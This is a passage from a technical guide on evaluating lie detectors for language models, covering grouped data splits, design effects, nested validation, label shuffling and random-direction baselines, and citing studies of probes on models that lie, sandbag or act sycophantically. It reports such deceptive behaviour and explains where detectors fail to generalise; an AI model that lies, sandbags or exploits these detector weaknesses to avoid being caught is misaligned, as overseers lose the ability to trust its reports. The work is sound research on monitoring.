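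## Splitting the data by question, scenario and kind of lie

The calculations so far have mostly treated transcripts as independent, but many transcripts in a lie-detection dataset share a question, a system prompt or a whole scenario. If related transcripts end up in both the training and the test data, a detector's test score can be too high even if the developer tried only one configuration. Even when the developer keeps related transcripts on the same side of the split, the test set provides less information than the same number of independent transcripts would.

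### Near-copies on both sides

The simplest test set is a random share of the transcripts, say 30%. For a Liars' Bench statement with m transcripts, the chance that at least one of a test transcript's m − 1 relatives lands in the training data is

1 − 0.3ᵐ⁻¹

With six transcripts, the fewest for any statement, this is 99.8%, so the detector has already met almost every statement in the test set.

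How much this raises the score depends on the labels. Suppose a dataset uses 20 system prompts, ten that tell the model to lie and ten that tell it to be honest. A probe can learn to recognise the 20 prompts and score close to 1.0 on a random split, although it would do no better than chance on a 21st prompt. Recognising the prompt doesn't help if every prompt leads to as many lies as honest replies, but a flexible detector can still gain from a question that appears in both the training and test data. For example, if it has learned from the training transcripts that Bishkek is a city, it can mark any reply that denies this as a lie.

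A grouped split prevents this by keeping all transcripts that share a prompt or a question on the same side of the split. In cross-validation, the developer assigns whole groups, rather than single transcripts, to folds.

### Which transcripts to keep together

Developers can group transcripts by units of increasing breadth.

| Kept on one side | What the score then estimates |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | Accuracy on further replies to questions in the training data |
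| All transcripts with the same question | Accuracy on new questions in familiar scenarios |
| All transcripts from the same scenario | Accuracy in new scenarios written in the same way |
| A whole dataset | Accuracy on data that someone collected in a different way |
| A whole kind of lie | Accuracy on lies whose form or motive is missing from the training data |

The right way to split the data depends on how the detector will be used. A company that monitors one assistant with a fixed system prompt will mainly see new questions, so grouping by question may be enough. An auditor looking for unknown motives to lie needs to test the detector on kinds of lies that were not in the training data.

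Whether a random split is optimistically biased also depends on how the detector will be used. A random split estimates performance correctly if the detector will only be used on the same 20 prompts. But if it will be used on new prompts written by the same people or models, a random split overestimates performance, and splitting by scenario corrects the bias.

Splitting the data by one unit can leave another shared between the training and test sets. If Cooney and colleagues had split only the trivia questions, the same system prompts would have appeared in both their tuning and test data, so they made sure the two sets shared neither questions nor prompts. Separating both within a single existing dataset means discarding many transcripts. If a developer holds out a fifth of the questions and a fifth of the prompts, 16/25 of the transcripts remain for training and 1/25 for testing. The developer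 has to discard the other 8/25, which combine a training question with a test prompt or the reverse.

### How much information related transcripts carry

Suppose a test set has k scenarios with m transcripts each, n = km in total. Let s² be the variance of the result on one transcript, and r the correlation between the results on two transcripts from the same scenario. The variance of the average result combines n variances and n(m − 1) covariances:

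[ n s² + n(m − 1) r s² ] / n² = (s²/n) · [ 1 + (m − 1) r ]

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)r the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent transcripts that would carry the same information. For 200 transcripts from 10 scenarios with a correlation of 0.3,

design effect = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7,  equivalent number = 200 / 6.7 ≈ 30

The table shows what happens at the same correlation if the developer adds transcripts or scenarios.

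| Scenarios | Transcripts per scenario | Total | Equivalent independent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 31 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Ten scenarios can't provide the equivalent of more than k/r, or 33, independent transcripts, however many transcripts a developer generates from them. Adding new scenarios therefore helps far more than generating more transcripts from the existing ones.

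A design effect of 6.7 makes the standard error 2.6 times as large. An accuracy of 80% on the 200 transcripts is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, instead of 5.5. The optimistic bias from choosing among configurations is proportional to the standard error, so it grows by the same factor if the candidates' errors are as correlated with one another as before. If honest replies come in groups of 20, supporting a false positive rate of 1% takes roughly 2,000 of them instead of 299.

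The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and developers should estimate it from their own results. The formula is only a rough guide for AUROC, because part of the shared error cancels if a scenario raises the scores of its lies and its honest replies equally.

Repeated training runs can be related in the same way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* trained each lie-detection probe 64 times, using eight random splits of the data and eight random starting points for each split. Treating all 64 runs as independent would typically have made the confidence intervals 2.1 times too narrow. Part of that difference is the extra width that any interval based on only eight values needs. The rest corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between runs that share a split.

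The study's contour plots show the best of the 64 test scores, while its tables give the mean. For small probes that read only the text, the best score was 0.015 to 0.049 above the mean. Some of that gap is due to luck in which statements landed in the test set, so the means are the figures to use.

### When grouping by question changes little

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found exact duplicates in a control experiment. The main experiment used two fine-tuned versions of each of five small models, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. A probe distinguished the two versions' activations almost perfectly. The control used two more versions, fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished these almost perfectly too.

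Some data leaked between the training and test sets, because short or formulaic replies could produce identical averaged activations and random folds put some copies in each set. But when Zolfaghari kept identical copies in the same fold, the control probe's AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00, so the leak didn't explain the score. Fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace in the activations whatever data a researcher uses.

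Grouping the questions can't remove that trace, because every honest reply comes from one fine-tuned model and every dishonest reply from another. The data would have to be split by fine-tuned model, and each label has only one. A researcher could test for the problem by fine-tuning several honest and several dishonest versions and holding out whole versions. Zolfaghari trained three pairs for one of the models but reports the results for each pair separately. The trace and the honesty signal pointed in largely different directions, which suggests that the trace doesn't account for the whole signal.

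When Zolfaghari grouped the main experiment by question, the AUROC fell by less than 0.007 for most models and by no more than 0.019 for any. Rewording 106 held-out questions lowered the probe's AUROC much more, to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether it replaced words, changed the sentence structure or translated the question into another language and back.

Zolfaghari concludes that the probe depends on the wording of the questions. That is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper: the same kind of probe scored at least 0.993 on entirely different exam questions for four of the five models. A change of models could explain both results. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and the models in the rewording test may have been fine-tuned with different settings. If the probe partly detects a particular fine-tuning run, it would work when the same models are asked new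 questions and fail when different models are asked reworded ones.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* also found almost no difference between random and grouped splits. Its probes detect an error planted in an earlier step of an arithmetic problem. Such an error is not a lie, but the data have a similar structure. The researchers generated 1,400 versions of 500 problems, some correct and some with an error. Keeping all versions of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When they left each of five types of error out of training in turn, the AUROC on that type stayed above 0.91 for every model.

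In both studies, every question appears with both honest and lying responses, so recognising a question doesn't help a detector tell whether the response is a lie. This probably explains much of the agreement between the splits. Results could differ greatly on datasets where some scenarios produce only lies. The arithmetic problems also came from 12 templates, so splitting by problem still left the same templates in both the training and test data.

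### Larger drops across datasets and kinds of lies

Scores fall much further when the test data come from another dataset. The replication of the Apollo Research probes on five smaller models, described earlier, trained a probe on each of three datasets and tested each probe on all three. On held-out dialogues from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468.

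Some of the results behind that average were strongly reversed. Probes trained on roleplaying scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. The roleplaying data contain free dialogue and the sandbagging data contain multiple-choice answers, and the probes may have learned features of the format that happened to be associated with honest replies in the sandbagging data.

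Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a smaller drop with a different method. They collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging and false explanations of the model's own reasoning, and fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half the kinds of lies to detect whether a transcript contained one. On those kinds, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, and neither longer training nor more varied training data closed the gap.

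The apparent similarity of two settings was a better predictor of transfer than the researchers' categories. Detectors trained on a model's false denials that it could handle pictures made of text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves. In both settings, the model pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Holding out one kind of lie can therefore still give an inflated score if a similar kind stays in the training data.

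*Audits* trained probes on instructed lies, split by statement, and tested them on new statements and on other kinds of lies. It shows how both scores change with the amount of training data. The first row of this table covers the largest probes, and the second averages over all probe sizes.

| Training transcripts | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new statements | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
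| AUROC on other kinds of lies | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.689 | 0.668 |

By 3,000 transcripts, the data included every available training statement, so later additions mostly repeated earlier ones. The researchers suggest that the extra data also fitted the probe more closely to one kind of lie. Transfer fell in seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set and rose in the other four.

The results at 3,000 transcripts also varied widely by kind of lie.

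| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 | – |
| Denial of knowing the answer | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.870 | – |
| The same, among denials only | 0.623 | 0.689 | 0.624 | – |
| False self-description | 0.806 | – | – | 0.793 |

The third row compares dishonest denials with honest ones, so a probe can no longer separate the two by detecting denials. The AUROC of Qwen's probe falls from 0.870 to 0.624, which suggests that it had mostly been detecting denials.

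These drops come mainly from distribution shift, and optimistic bias can't account for them. In the audit study, the researchers chose the training settings by cross-validation grouped by statement and used the test statements only for scoring. The replication used a layer fixed in advance. Hopkins and colleagues used a validation score to decide when to stop training, and in Roth's experiments even stopping at the best test score added only 0.008 on average. Random folds may have raised the replication's within-dataset scores somewhat, but lowering them by 0.05 would still leave a drop of more than 0.35.

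### Few groups give noisy scores

A developer who holds out whole kinds of lies has only a few results to average. Llama's three separate kinds in the table above have AUROCs of 0.492, 0.559 and 0.806. Their mean is 0.619 and their standard deviation is 0.165, so the standard error is

0.165 / √3 = 0.095

With only three values, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from about 0.21 to the top of the scale. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the three sets about the average score on kinds of lies in general, even though they contain more than 4,500 replies. Two of the sets also draw on the same pool of hazardous questions.

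Leaving out one scenario at a time when there are only a few raises the same difficulty and some practical ones. A scenario with only lies has no AUROC of its own. The developer can pool the scores from all the folds, but each fold has a different probe, and the probes' scores may not be on the same scale. Each probe also trains on fewer scenarios than the final detector will, which can make the estimate slightly too low.

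A developer should therefore publish the score for every held-out group alongside the average, and spend any remaining effort on adding new groups. Choosing a layer or prompt by its average score over three or four held-out kinds of lie is also risky, because that average is so noisy that the winner's score could be far too high, even if every split was properly grouped.

### Cues that no split removes

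Grouping works when a misleading cue is specific to particular scenarios. If the same cue accompanies the label in every scenario, it appears in both the training and test data, however they are split. In the persona data of von Klinski and colleagues, every honest reply followed a helpful-assistant prompt and every lie followed one of 15 persona prompts. Even if the flat-earther persona were held out, the type of prompt would still perfectly predict the label.

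The researchers' shared-persona test removes this cue by placing both replies after the same persona prompt. The table compares several probes on Llama-3.3-70B, including one the researchers designed. The last column shows the results of the formatting-instruction test described earlier.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Shared persona prompt | Wrong answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
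| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo Research) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (Apollo Research) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mix | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes did worse when both replies shared a prompt. The fourth hardly changed, probably because the prompt didn't help distinguish lies from true answers in its training data either. But the two tests differ in more than the prompt cue. Under a persona prompt, the true answer is unlikely and goes against the instruction, so a probe that tracks likelihood or obedience will also do badly.

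Von Klinski and colleagues built their new mix to break these links. They combined simple true and false statements with questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The resulting probe did best on both persona tests. Since they designed it in response to the other probes' failures, its scores still need to be confirmed on cues they hadn't thought of. Such cues probably exist, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on all three of their tests for specific cues but had an AUROC of only 0.171 with shared persona prompts.

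Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, takes the problem to its limit with a small game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the ally trials to read the true bit. The true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always equal there, so a probe trained to read the expected answer would have exactly the same labels and come out identical. With a rival the two are always opposite, which means that

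AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

In a Gemma model that always answered rivals falsely, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000, so the information was still present. The second probe had about twice as much training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

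Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. No split of the ally trials could have revealed this difference, because a developer can only tell such probes apart with data in which the true bit and the expected answer differ.

### Labels that researchers dispute

Splitting the data also can't correct wrong labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to achieve something by creating a false belief.

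Some deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may simply have learned a response to the name.

Role-play is ambiguous too. In one benchmark prompt, a secret-service agent has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before giving the false assurance. The benchmark labels this reply dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader.

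Prompts may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop that identity, whereas a message saying that the role-play was over almost always worked for the benchmark's characters. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

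Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but incomplete.

| Workaround | What remains difficult |
|---|---|
| Detect known falsehoods instead of intent to deceive | Researchers must still establish what the model believes, and role-play stays ambiguous |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model never spells out gets an honest label |
| Fine-tune a belief into the model | Researchers must check that the model holds it, by the same uncertain methods |
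| Study deception in ordinary use | The behaviour has more possible explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | Nobody can test this without trusted examples of strategic deception |

Liars' Bench takes the first approach, as do von Klinski and colleagues. Judging replies by the persona's beliefs instead of the default assistant's would swap every label in the shared-persona test, which would change the "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC from 0.328 to 0.672.

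Labels can be unreliable even when researchers agree on a definition. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies with simple rules, such as whether an answer changed under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answers, it changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% of those for one kind of sycophancy.

Random labelling errors lower a detector's score. With equal numbers of lies and honest replies and a share e of wrong labels in each group, a true AUROC of A becomes

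e + (1 − 2e)A

If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.725, and a perfect one would score only 0.75. The fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on the reviewed labels, so at most about 5% of those labels could be wrong at random. Systematic errors can be more common without lowering the score. If a rule wrongly labels every changed answer as a lie, a detector can learn to spot changed answers and will score well on any split.

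Cooney and colleagues combined two of the workarounds. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict. They then trained 13 models of their own so that the hidden belief appears in their written reasoning. For example, one model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, uses feminine word endings in a French translation, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

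The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. A judge that reads the reasoning reached 0.82. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is partly unavoidable, because researchers must already be able to detect the lie in at least one setting to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says.

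## Nested validation and shuffled labels

Grouped folds keep related transcripts together, but they don't remove the bias from choosing a configuration and scoring it on the same folds. Nested validation avoids this bias by running a complete search inside each training fold and scoring the chosen configuration on data the search never used.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer has labelled transcripts from 50 scenarios and wants a probe for a 32-layer model. With three token rules and three regularisation strengths, there are 32 × 3 × 3 = 288 configurations.

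1. Run the language model over all the transcripts once and store the activations. This step doesn't use the labels.
2. Assign whole scenarios to five outer folds, with a similar share of lies in each.
3. Set one outer fold aside and assign the remaining scenarios, again whole, to five inner folds.
4. For each configuration, train a probe on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Rotate through all five and average the AUROCs.
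5. Keep the configuration with the highest average, using a tie-break fixed in advance, and retrain it on all the data outside the outer fold.
6. Score this probe once on the outer fold.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other outer folds and average the five outer AUROCs.

Rescaling, feature selection, threshold setting and anything else that learns from the data must also happen inside the training folds. Korkmaz (2026) uses *bioLeak*, a software package for grouped and nested validation, to show how scores can be inflated otherwise. On 40 simulated people with three measurements each, a classifier gets an AUROC of 0.54. Adding each person's average label as a feature raises this to 0.92, even though every fold keeps each person's measurements together.

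Both the inner and outer folds need to be grouped by scenario. Baygin and colleagues point out that if the inner folds split scenarios, the search can favour configurations that recognise a scenario. The outer score is still not inflated, but the developer ends up with a worse detector.

### What the average estimates

The result of step 7 is

nested score = (1/5) Σₖ AUROC( probe chosen and trained without fold k, scored on fold k )

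The nested score estimates how well the search procedure does on average, rather than how well any one probe does. The five outer probes may have five different configurations, and the developer won't use any of these probes. To get the final probe, the developer runs the inner search once more on all 50 scenarios and trains a probe on them with the winning configuration. That probe has no test score of its own. The nested score is usually a slightly low estimate because each outer search had only 40 scenarios to learn from.

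If the search in one of five outer folds picks a poor layer, that fold's low score stays in the average because the final search could also pick one.

A developer with a large test set that nobody has used for any choice doesn't need the outer loop. Bajwa and Poesio used a test set like this instead, and so did *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals*.

### Cost

With K outer folds, J inner folds and C configurations, nested validation trains

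K × (J × C + 1)

probes, which is 5 × (5 × 288 + 1) = 7,205 here. If one probe takes a hundredth of a second to train, the whole procedure takes 72 seconds. The expensive part, running the language model, happens only once. A judge is simpler still, because the developer can collect each prompt's ratings once and then choose among prompts inside each fold without any training.

Larger searches are harder to nest because they need more fits. Baygin and colleagues work through five settings with four values each, which make 1,024 combinations and need 51,210 fits with ten outer and five inner folds. Trying 100 random combinations in each outer fold reduces this to 5,010 fits. Using three inner folds instead of five reduces the number of fits for the full search by 40%.

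### Noise on small datasets

Nested scores tend to vary more than the scores they replace. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on small samples, in which nesting removed the inflation but increased the variance. The inflation was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, which is the size of most lie-detection test sets.

An ordinary winner's score is steady partly because it was selected as the highest. The highest of ten independent normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single draw. Selection therefore makes the winner's score vary less, but also biases it upward.

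Even without a search, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 studies with 80 examples each and estimated the accuracy of a linear classifier by ten-fold cross-validation. The estimates had a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points across studies. A developer with one dataset can't measure this variation from the spread of the five outer scores, because the folds share most of their training data. Resampling whole scenarios gives a better estimate of the uncertainty, though it misses some of it if the probes aren't retrained.

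### When the folds choose different layers

The inner search may select different layers in different folds, which is not necessarily a problem. If it selects layers 13, 14 and 15 and the outer scores are about the same, the layers are probably near-equivalent. If it selects layers 5, 14 and 28 and the outer scores vary widely, it has too little data to tell good layers from bad ones, and a shorter list of candidates would probably work better.

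The developer should report the configuration and score for every outer fold, and list every candidate. Choosing the layer from the outer fold with the highest score would reintroduce the bias. The developer should instead choose the final layer by running the search on all the data, under a rule fixed beforehand.

How the developer combines the folds also matters. Baygin and colleagues generally prefer to pool all the held-out scores and calculate one AUROC. This can be misleading when the folds use probes from different layers, because a score of 2 at layer 5 doesn't mean the same thing as a score of 2 at layer 28. Calculating an AUROC for each fold and averaging the results avoids comparing scores from different layers.

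Comparisons between language models also need the same number of candidate layers for each model. Acharya and colleagues at first probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates and so more chances of a high score by luck. This bias can look like an improvement with model size. They switched to 12 evenly spaced layers for every model and found that the remaining selection bias was not consistently larger in deeper models.

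### The validation guide's scenarios

Baygin and colleagues illustrate common mistakes with invented medical datasets. They made up the numbers of right and wrong predictions, so the figures in this table show how each mistake works but don't measure its typical size.

| Mistake | Accuracy with the mistake | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features before cross-validation, with random labels | 93.3% | 51.7% |
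| Splitting one person's brain recordings across folds | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| Splitting a patient's two eyes across folds | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Mixing hospitals, when the classifier is meant for a new one | 93.0% | 76.7% |
| Rescaling with the test rows included | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| Reporting the best of 50 classifiers on one test set | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The first row is for a dataset of 60 examples with 10,000 noise features and randomly assigned labels, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. When the analyst ranks the features on all 60 labels before cross-validation, the classifier gets 56 of the 60 right. When the analyst does the ranking and tuning within each training fold, the classifier gets 31 right.

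The 93.3% is invented but realistic. By the calculation used earlier for 8,192 activation entries, the best 20 of 10,000 noise features would separate the two groups by about 3.9 standard deviations, enough for an accuracy of about 97%. The rescaling example is much less typical. Its loss of 5.8 points comes from small batches with deliberately large differences and is far larger than the effect Roth measured on real datasets.

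Nested validation corrects the first mistake and can replace the selection step in the last. Adding more loops does not fix the other four, which require splitting the data by the right groups or fitting the rescaling step inside each fold.

### A comparison that could not find the bias

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers and tested whether tuning had inflated the probes' scores. The ordinary cross-validated AUROC minus the nested one was +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. The researchers concluded that their reported scores were unbiased.

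But the ordinary score used a fixed setting of eight dimensions, so it wasn't the highest of several scores and had little selection bias to detect. The negative result for GPT-2-Large probably means eight was a poor choice, since the paper's sweep gave 0.741 at eight dimensions and 0.791 at three. The nested search covered only the number of dimensions, although the researchers had also chosen layers by their cross-validated test scores. A fair comparison would subtract the nested score from the best score in the full sweep.

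### Shuffling the labels

A developer can also test whether luck alone could have produced a search's best score by shuffling the labels, so that they carry no information, and repeating the search.

1. Run the whole search on the real labels and record the best score, T.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the whole search again, including any feature selection and tuning.
3. Record the best score from that run, whichever configuration produced it.
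4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Count the shuffled runs that scored at least T. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can't be zero. With 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/201, or 0.00498. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), all five sets of representations got this minimum value although their scores differed, so p-values at the minimum can't be used to rank detectors.

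The score in step 1 can be the best ordinary cross-validation score, because selection raises the scores from the shuffled runs just as much. For the 288 configurations, 200 shuffles then take 288,000 fits, or 48 minutes at 0.01 seconds per fit. Shuffling the full nested procedure would take four hours.

Leaving any step out of the shuffled runs can make the test useless. Suppose the developer in the earlier example selects the 20 noise features first and shuffles the labels only afterward. The shuffled scores then fall to around 0.5, and the score of 0.98 on the real labels is higher than all of them even though it is meaningless. If the developer reruns the selection after each shuffle, the shuffled scores are also about 0.98, which reveals the mistake.

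*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a less obvious case in a study that used probes to check whether a model had trained on benchmark questions. Braun subtracted an estimated correction from each result but kept the correction fixed while shuffling the labels. When Braun re-estimated the correction on different random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled scores. Including this variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

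### Which labels may change places

The shuffle must preserve the structure of the data. If every question has one honest reply and one lie, the developer should toss a coin for each question and swap its two labels if the coin lands heads. Every shuffled dataset then still has one "honest" label and one "lie" label per question.

If each scenario contains only lies or only honest replies, the developer has to shuffle labels by whole scenario. Shuffling the labels of individual transcripts would treat the 200 transcripts from ten scenarios as independent. With the design effect of 6.7 calculated earlier, the spread of the shuffled scores would be roughly 2.6 times too small, and chance results would look significant.

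Ten scenarios, five of each kind, can be labelled in only 252 ways. Reversing every label gives the same AUROC, because the retrained probe's predictions reverse too. The real labelling and its reverse therefore always score the same, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/252, or about 0.008, however many shuffles are run.

### Why each layer's own test is not enough

In this invented example, a developer compares three layers and shuffles the labels nine times, using each set of shuffled labels for all three layers.

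| Labels | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Shuffle 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shuffle 6 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Shuffle 7 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
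| Shuffle 8 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Shuffle 9 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Layer 20 has the highest score, 0.67. None of its shuffled scores is that high, so its p-value taken alone is 1/10, the lowest that nine shuffles allow. But the developer would have reported whichever layer scored highest, and in three of the nine shuffled runs some layer scored above 0.67. The p-value for the highest score is therefore 4/10.

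Testing layer 20 separately measures how often chance would produce a score this high at that layer, but doesn't account for the other layers searched. With 20 independent layers and no real signal, at least one would pass its own 5% test in 64% of searches. Using the highest shuffled score across all layers corrects for this, even when layers are correlated. If the scores of neighbouring layers rise and fall together, searching more layers raises the highest shuffled score less, so the test is less strict.

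*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this test to a much larger search. It examined 1,089 places inside Mistral-7B, most of them attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It looked for places where the model's arrangement of demographic groups matches the one given by their answers to real opinion surveys, measured by rank correlation. With the groups shuffled, the best of 1,024 heads reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in the top 5% of runs, depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.4 for a head could therefore be noise.

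### One hundred items and 8,192 features

*From Behavior to Mechanism* is a useful case because it took several precautions but missed one. The researcher wanted to predict whether Llama-3.3-70B would answer an awkward request or ask a clarifying question, which it did for 42 of 100 prompts. The probe's input was 8,192 numbers from the last token before the reply.

The researcher tested 20 layers, every fourth one from 0 to 76. At each layer, they measured balanced accuracy with five-fold cross-validation and chose the regularisation in a nested inner loop. They also shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and reran the entire procedure each time. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, and peaked at 0.866. At every tested layer from 16 onwards, the score with the real labels was higher than all 200 scores with shuffled labels (p ≈ 0.005).

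The accuracy of 0.87 in the paper's summary is the highest of 20 layers, so the layer was chosen using the same data that the probe was scored on. The paper is therefore wrong to say that no choice about the probe used these data, although this is true of the regularisation. The paper reports no correction for choosing the layer this way. The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by 20, gives 0.10, but only because 200 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.005. Comparing 0.87 with the highest accuracy across layers in each shuffle would avoid this problem. If the researcher used the same shuffles at every layer, the existing scores are enough to make this comparison.

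The signal would almost certainly survive a comparison with the best shuffled score across all 20 layers. Layer 0 was the only layer that did not beat its shuffled scores, so chance can apparently produce a score of about 0.63 there. If shuffled scores exceeded 0.63 in 5% of runs at every layer, and the layers were independent, the best of the 20 would exceed about 0.72 in 5% of runs, and the real peak was far above 0.72.

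The exact peak accuracy is less certain. The 11 layers from 36 to 76 score about the same, and with 100 items the standard error at this accuracy is about 0.035. If these layers were equally accurate and their errors correlated at 0.85, the highest score would be about 0.02 too high, and the true accuracy would be near 0.85.

The study also shows that a shuffling test rules out little. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had written none of the replies, reached 0.72 because some prompts were more ambiguous than others. A probe that measures only a prompt's ambiguity can pass a shuffling test, since ambiguity does predict the label. The evidence for something specific to the larger model is the difference of about 14 points between its probe and the one on Llama-3.2-1B.

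### Random directions

Some detectors don't learn from labels. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, looks for a direction in which the "Yes" and "No" answers to a question get opposite verdicts. Comparing such a detector's accuracy with 50% can be misleading, because an arbitrary direction may score well above 50%.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* measured this by scoring probes with random, untrained weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The original evaluation reversed a probe's predictions whenever its test accuracy was below 50%, and the random probes were scored the same way. Without these reversals they would average 50%, since every direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite. Luck in a finite test set explains little of the 75%, because choosing the better sign for a useless probe on 100 balanced items adds only about four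 points. Most of these random directions must therefore have picked up something related to the answer, whether positively or negatively.

One of the method's developers replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are compatible with using random probes as the baseline.

Al Zami and colleagues compared their role-play directions with the range containing the middle 95% of AUROCs from random directions. They kept only honest and dishonest denials with the same wording from Llama's hazardous-knowledge dataset. Three role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, above the chance level of 0.5 but within the random range, which extended up to 0.733. In another dataset where lies and honest answers are both denials, the best role-play direction reached 0.641 after a search over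 layers, also well within the random range.

The random directions should go through the same search as the detector. If a developer reports the best of 20 layers, each random draw should also be scored at its best layer. Robbani did something similar, using the same method to choose the best of 1,024 attention heads and the best of 1,024 random projections of the same size. For age and party, the chosen heads had a held-out correlation of 0.52 and the projections 0.42. For education and income, the gap was only 0.05. For a role-play direction, directions built from randomly chosen characters might be a closer match than purely random ones.

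The three baselines test different null hypotheses.

| Baseline | Null hypothesis | What can still explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations have no relation to the labels | Wording, topic or any other cue that goes with the label |
| Random directions | The detector's direction is no better than an arbitrary one | A cue that this direction follows more closely than most |
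| A model that didn't write the replies | The original model's activations add nothing to what another model reads in the text | A better reading of the same text by the larger model |

A shuffling test and a random-direction test can give different results. On the full hazardous-knowledge dataset, the role-play direction would easily pass a shuffling test but would fail the random-direction test, because its AUROC of 0.912 is below the 0.926 that the top 2.5% of random directions reached.

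### Significant scores can still be too high

A small p-value makes it unlikely that luck produced the whole score, but luck may still have raised it. In the earlier example with 16 equally good probes and independent errors, the best-scoring probe's AUROC averaged 0.83, while its true value was 0.70. If the probes had no signal, the best of the 16 would exceed about 0.73 in only 5% of searches. A score of 0.83 is therefore clearly significant, even though it overstates the probe's true AUROC by 0.13.

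Robbani's results show both effects on real data. The held-out column gives the range of scores from two methods that chose the head on some of the prompts or groups and tested it on the rest.

| Groups | Best head as selected | Held-out | p-value for the maximum |
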